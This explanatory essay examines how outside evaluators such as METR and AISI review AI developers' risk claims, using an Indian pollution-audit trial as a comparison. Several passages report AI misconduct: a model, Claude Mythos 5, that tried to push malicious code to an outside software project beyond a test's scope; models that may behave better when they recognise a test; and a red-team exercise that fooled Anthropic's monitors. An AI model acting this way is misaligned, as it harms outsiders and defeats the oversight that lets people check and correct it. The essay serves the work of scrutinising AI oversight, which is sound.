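In its risk report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe, pervasive form of misalignment that nobody had noticed. It gave four arguments, each of which supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they rely on separate evidence. One of these arguments relied on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and another on its tests of the current ones. Both could be wrong for the same reason if models can recognise tests. Anthropic listed this possibility among the report's limitations,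 and METR had raised the same concern about Opus 4.6.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October and described their review as relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented on a draft, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology but didn't change any conclusions.

METR had used a different format in September for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final version for Anthropic's system card (METR, 2026). Anthropic's edits may have corrected errors or softened criticism, but readers can't tell which because METR didn't publish its first draft beside the final one. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of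 its own.

### The disputed early-warning threshold

The disagreement over automated research was harder to resolve. In August, Anthropic held that its models had not yet crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress driven substantially by automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to the company's main software, which made research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe it was twice as fast.

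These statements are compatible. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster. The work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67

because the other half takes as long as before. Even if AI made programming instantaneous, the work would only become twice as fast. So Claude's share of the code doesn't reveal whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. To find out, someone has to measure the pace of progress itself.

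METR did such a review with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. In November it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

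Anthropic and METR may disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Anthropic was less confident in its verdict than before, and calling something "plausible" is a weak claim. If Anthropic put the chance that it had crossed the threshold at 35% and METR put it at 50%, both could have written what they did.

The dates may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic wrote in August, and METR had three more months of data. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. Later results can reveal a trend that had already begun in July, so METR may have been right about July even if Anthropic's verdict was reasonable at the time.

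The choice of baseline matters as well. Anthropic compares today's pace with the pace before AI sped up research. METR's comparison period runs until October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. If AI had made progress 10% faster during that period, a measured increase of 1.9 times would correspond to

1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09

times the pace without AI, which is above the threshold. Anthropic and METR could agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts because of this correction.

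People at METR also differed in how strongly they stated the finding. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that, on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed." Her statement was about November and METR's review was about July, so they don't conflict. But a reader who saw only METR's official wording wouldn't know that at least one informed employee held a firmer view.

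Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

### Two reports on the same incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why this happened.

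Anthropic and AISI agree on most of the facts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm but still considered it serious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared and newer models to be much less aggressive.

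They also agree that Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor evidence, that the people it was targeting were simulated, which made it seem acceptable to continue. Anthropic had found a similar bias when it investigated an earlier incident. Its monitoring software would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in that incident, Anthropic found, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

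The main difference is over why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed. AISI couldn't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised that someone was testing them. In AISI's technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack people outside its assigned task:

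| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the reasoning of newer Anthropic models did so much more often. When AISI asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models did so more reliably.

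We can work out how much this awareness would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is really as aggressive as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of the runs in which it doesn't notice the test, and never attacking when it does. To bring its overall rate down to 0.3%, it would have to notice the test in

1 − (0.3 / 60) = 99.5%

of runs. For Opus 5, the figure is about 98%. Those are demanding requirements, which is some evidence that alignment also improved. But they are not impossible, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

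When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't attack, their stated reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles. We would also expect this difference if training had improved the newer models' judgement, but a model that suspects it is being tested might write what it thinks the testers want to read.

Both explanations may be partly true. Anthropic knows how it changed its training, while Järviniemi and colleagues note that they lack this information. To separate the explanations, testers would need scenarios so realistic that newer models rarely suspect they are being tested. If the models still refrained from misbehaving, better alignment would be the more likely reason. AISI is working to make its simulations more realistic.

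AISI describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the teams shared and discussed their findings, and a few researchers at each organisation could study the complete transcripts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never spoken. Their remaining disagreement is more informative because it remained after discussion between people who had seen the same records. A joint report might have hidden that disagreement with a sentence such as "several factors may explain the improvement". AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a third analysis.

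### OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR has also worked with other developers, but those exchanges show less about how each side's view changed. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Anthropic's private answers about Opus 4.6 similarly changed the reviewer's confidence.

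In early 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents METR's own assessment, not a review of an existing risk report from Google or OpenAI, so readers can't compare either developer's conclusions with METR's claim by claim, as they can for Anthropic.

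The fullest evidence about these exchanges therefore comes from one developer and one reviewer. Anthropic chose to open its reports to criticism, which a company that expected to do badly might not have done. Other developers might respond differently to the same objections.

### Which changes came from new evidence

The reviews contain several kinds of change, and they don't deserve equal weight:

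| What changed | Main cause |
|---|---|
| METR worried less about the rewards in Opus 4.6's training | New evidence, which Anthropic sent privately |
| METR removed nine issues from its review of the sabotage report in March | Mostly clearer explanations from Anthropic |
| METR weakened a sentence about the differences between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Wording, possibly for confidentiality |
| METR dropped its complaint about the survey summary | METR expected Anthropic to correct a factual error |
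| METR accepted that Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research | New evidence, partly from tests and public use |
| Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" | New evidence from incidents |

METR had fewer objections on 3 March than on 11 February, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had become safer. It was the same model, and METR's opinion of the overall risk hadn't changed. Clearer explanations made Anthropic's case easier to check, but they shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger unless they reveal a new fact or a better argument.

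Testing can settle some points that revising a text can't. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic try to defeat its own monitoring systems. METR (2026) describes a similar exercise in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would for an AI model that writes out its reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

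## How access, payment and veto rights move the result

METR could test Anthropic's monitors from the inside only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic chooses its outside evaluators, decides what they may see, and can remove parts of what they write. Each of these powers gives the company a chance to change a published estimate. Showing that it did so requires a second measurement that the company couldn't influence. The best experiment of this kind comes from pollution control in India.

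### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and air, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

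Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Together with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years:

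| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate averaging 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

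The researchers also had the colleges take readings at some factories with ordinary audits, so they could compare both kinds of audit with independent readings. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. If the limit was 100 and the true reading was 130, an auditor might write 95, which shows compliance and probably attracts less attention than 40 would.

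The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also closed 50% to 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the independent ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain it.

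Even with the higher fee, an auditor who expected no re-checks would have earned more by inventing the readings. The fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but taking all the measurements cost about 26,000 more than skipping them.

The factories responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

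Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days using the same equipment, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. The trial is strong evidence that control over an auditor can change a reported number, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI evaluation.

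### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates. It is funded by donations and refuses any made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data during its investigation that autumn.

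The company still chooses the evaluator, however. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models depends on developers for access, much as an auditor depends on clients for work.

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

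These are reasons to suspect an effect, but Gyges doesn't identify an estimate that METR changed because of them. There is also some evidence against an effect. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and by the autumn Anthropic had given METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A review that called the risk unacceptable shortly before a major release would be a harder test.

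AI regulators could adopt parts of the Gujarat reform. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into, though random assignment would require several qualified organisations. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with the AI company Hugging Face.

Re-checks might be easier to arrange. If a second team repeats 20% of an auditor's readings, someone who falsifies ten of them has a

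1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

chance of having at least one re-checked. Anthropic issues only a few risk reports a year, so checking one report in five could leave more than a year between checks. A second evaluator could instead re-examine a random fifth of the claims in every report. This requires tests that another team can repeat, which Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers important alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

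### From a veto to redactions

The right to stop publication could be more powerful than money, because readers may never learn that a blocked report existed. Until recently, Anthropic had this right over METR's work. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the company's August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, but the veto right might still have influenced what the reviewers wrote.

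Other companies have had some control too. In METR's pilot study of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report. They could then approve which parts of their non-public evidence METR used in the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, along with new terms. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

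The change makes it much harder to hide an unfavourable conclusion. As the bargaining model showed, readers can't correct for blocked reports unless they know how many there were, but they can at least allow for a redaction if METR tells them about it.

The redaction terms for METR's largest investigation, its November assessment of research at Anthropic, look broader than the ones Anthropic announced in October. METR wrote that the company could redact "any non-public information". METR began this work in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the difference. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

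### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI had sped up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. These are the results that Bot Mutiny reports:

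| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for about

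0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

of it. That would satisfy the part of Anthropic's early-warning threshold that asks whether automation explains a substantial share. Whether the pace has doubled is harder to say, because the other analyses fall on both sides of 2.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing its models with theirs could understate its progress. Someone who chose the analysis could therefore put the result on either side of the threshold without falsifying any data.

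Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might settle this. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

Mowshowitz infers that the published index is only the case METR was allowed to make, and that METR has a stronger case it couldn't publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't tell how much the hidden evidence changed METR's estimate, or whether all of it changed the estimate in the same direction. METR could publish two figures, one based only on the evidence readers can see and one based on all of it. If the first were 1.6 and the second 2, readers would know the direction and size of the hidden evidence's overall effect without learning any technical secrets.

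The redactions mattered much less in METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato listed them on the forum LessWrong: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

### A private estimate and a public sentence

METR's access also let it compare two versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed a factor of 2.

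METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". For example, if the error in that estimate were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not to zero.

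This is the closest these exchanges come to a documented effect of control over publication. The public sentence sounds more certain than the private estimate. The effect is on the wording, since nobody has shown that Anthropic changed its number. Anthropic had also said publicly that it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

A single figure of 1.97 against a limit of 2 is no evidence of manipulation, because a quantity that rises from 1 to 3 has to pass through 1.97. Duflo and colleagues could detect a pattern at the factories in Gujarat because they had many readings and independent checks. If honest estimates near a threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that ten unrelated ones would all fall below would be 1 in 1,024. AI developers have published far too few comparable figures for such a test.

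### The case for redaction

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the November redactions more specifically, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The argument for redaction is partly commercial, but it is also about safety. If METR had published a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research, competitors could have copied the methods, and the acceleration METR was measuring might have spread. Companies might also refuse to open their files without a right to redact. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report.

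Redactions can mislead readers even when each one protects a real secret. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six pointing to a large speed-up and four to a small one. A method that works is more useful to competitors than one that failed, so the company redacts five of the six and one of the four. Readers then see one piece of evidence for a large speed-up and three for a small one. An evaluator can prevent the worst distortion by basing its published conclusion on all the evidence, including the redacted parts, as METR did, but readers then have to trust its judgement.

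In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that trust is a poor foundation because the science of losing control of AI is too young for an "audit" in the usual sense. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If outsiders can't see the evidence, they can't develop the standards that auditors would need. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors apply existing rules.

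A possible compromise is to show the evidence to more people without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator could also examine the redacted evidence and state whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would keep trade secrets from most competitors, and the public would not have to rely on a single organisation's judgement, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

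### Governments as gatekeepers

Government institutes don't need developers as customers, but they may still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Developers can therefore influence what the institutes measure by deciding which models to share and when.

Missing models bias estimates of the frontier downward, because leaving out a model can lower the highest result but never raise it. Suppose the three best new models have time horizons of 12, 16 and 24 hours. An institute that receives all three will put the frontier at 24 hours, and one that doesn't receive the best will put it at 16. Late access has a similar effect. If time horizons double every four months, the frontier moves by about 41% in two months, so an institute that waits that long may report an outdated estimate.

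A government could produce the same effects by asking developers to give its own testers access first. An allied institute might then get a model late or not at all, and it would underestimate frontier capabilities even if its tests were perfect. Governments would also lose an independent check, because two institutes can compare results only on models both have tested. But testing in sequence could be useful if the first institute kept its results private until the second finished, since neither would influence the other.

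A government can also decide what its testers publish. Officials left dissents and qualifications in the classified estimate out of the public paper on Iraq's weapons, though the agencies' private judgements stayed the same. With AI, officials might have a good reason to withhold a result, for example if it described a working method of attack, but they might also withhold it because it embarrassed a domestic company or a minister. To tell which, an outside body would need to see the unpublished reports, or at least a list of the models tested and the reason for each omission.

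### Reasons to overstate the danger

In Gujarat, every factory wanted a low pollution reading. AI developers have more mixed interests, because the same figure can impress an investor and alarm a regulator.

Anthropic announced that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also reported that one of its models had made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster, compared with about three times for a model from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware pointed out that these figures were the company's own and unaudited, and that it had filed to go public only days before. A company about to go public has a reason to make its technology look powerful, but nobody has shown that the filing changed the figures.

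Outside estimates could also overstate capabilities. METR's main measurement relies on scores from Anthropic's index. If Anthropic had inflated only the recent scores, METR's figure of 1.9 would be too high, even if its analysts were independent. Independent tests of a random sample of the models would help check the scores.

Anthropic had reasons to favor both lower and higher estimates in 2026. A pace below 2 kept it under its own threshold. But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his argument. A company's interest in a number therefore doesn't by itself show whether it would favor a higher or lower one.

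Evaluators may benefit from alarming results too. A warning attracts more publicity than a finding that little has changed, and people who donate to a safety organisation are probably more worried about AI than most. METR's ban on donations from employees of AI companies removes one conflict of interest but doesn't address this one. METR could weaken this incentive by publishing its methods before it knows the results, and by reporting low estimates as prominently as high ones.

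National rivalry can also bias estimates in either direction. A US agency might want to show that American models are far ahead of Chinese ones, or exaggerate Chinese capabilities to win a bigger budget. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so a wish to show an American lead is less likely to explain its estimate of an eight-month lag. The British institute found an even larger disadvantage in some cyber tasks, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to American interests.

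### Who has the last word in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission, a public authority, makes the final administrative decision.

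The Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious and substantiated risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The developer can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

California lets developers estimate the risks of their own models. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish how they set their thresholds and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but no state official has to approve those assessments. The attorney general can sue a developer for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law protects statements that were reasonable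 and made in good faith.

The California law also allows developers to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A later investigator could therefore compare the public and private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state more say over disputed estimates, but the final version relies mainly on disclosure.

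Suppose a developer estimates that its research has sped up by a factor of 1.9, an evaluator estimates 2.1, and the developer's own threshold is 2. In California or New York, the developer's conclusion would normally stand if it had followed its published policy and described the evidence honestly. In the EU, the Commission could investigate and assess the danger itself, but it would still have to decide whether either figure showed a systemic risk, because the law doesn't adopt the developer's threshold.
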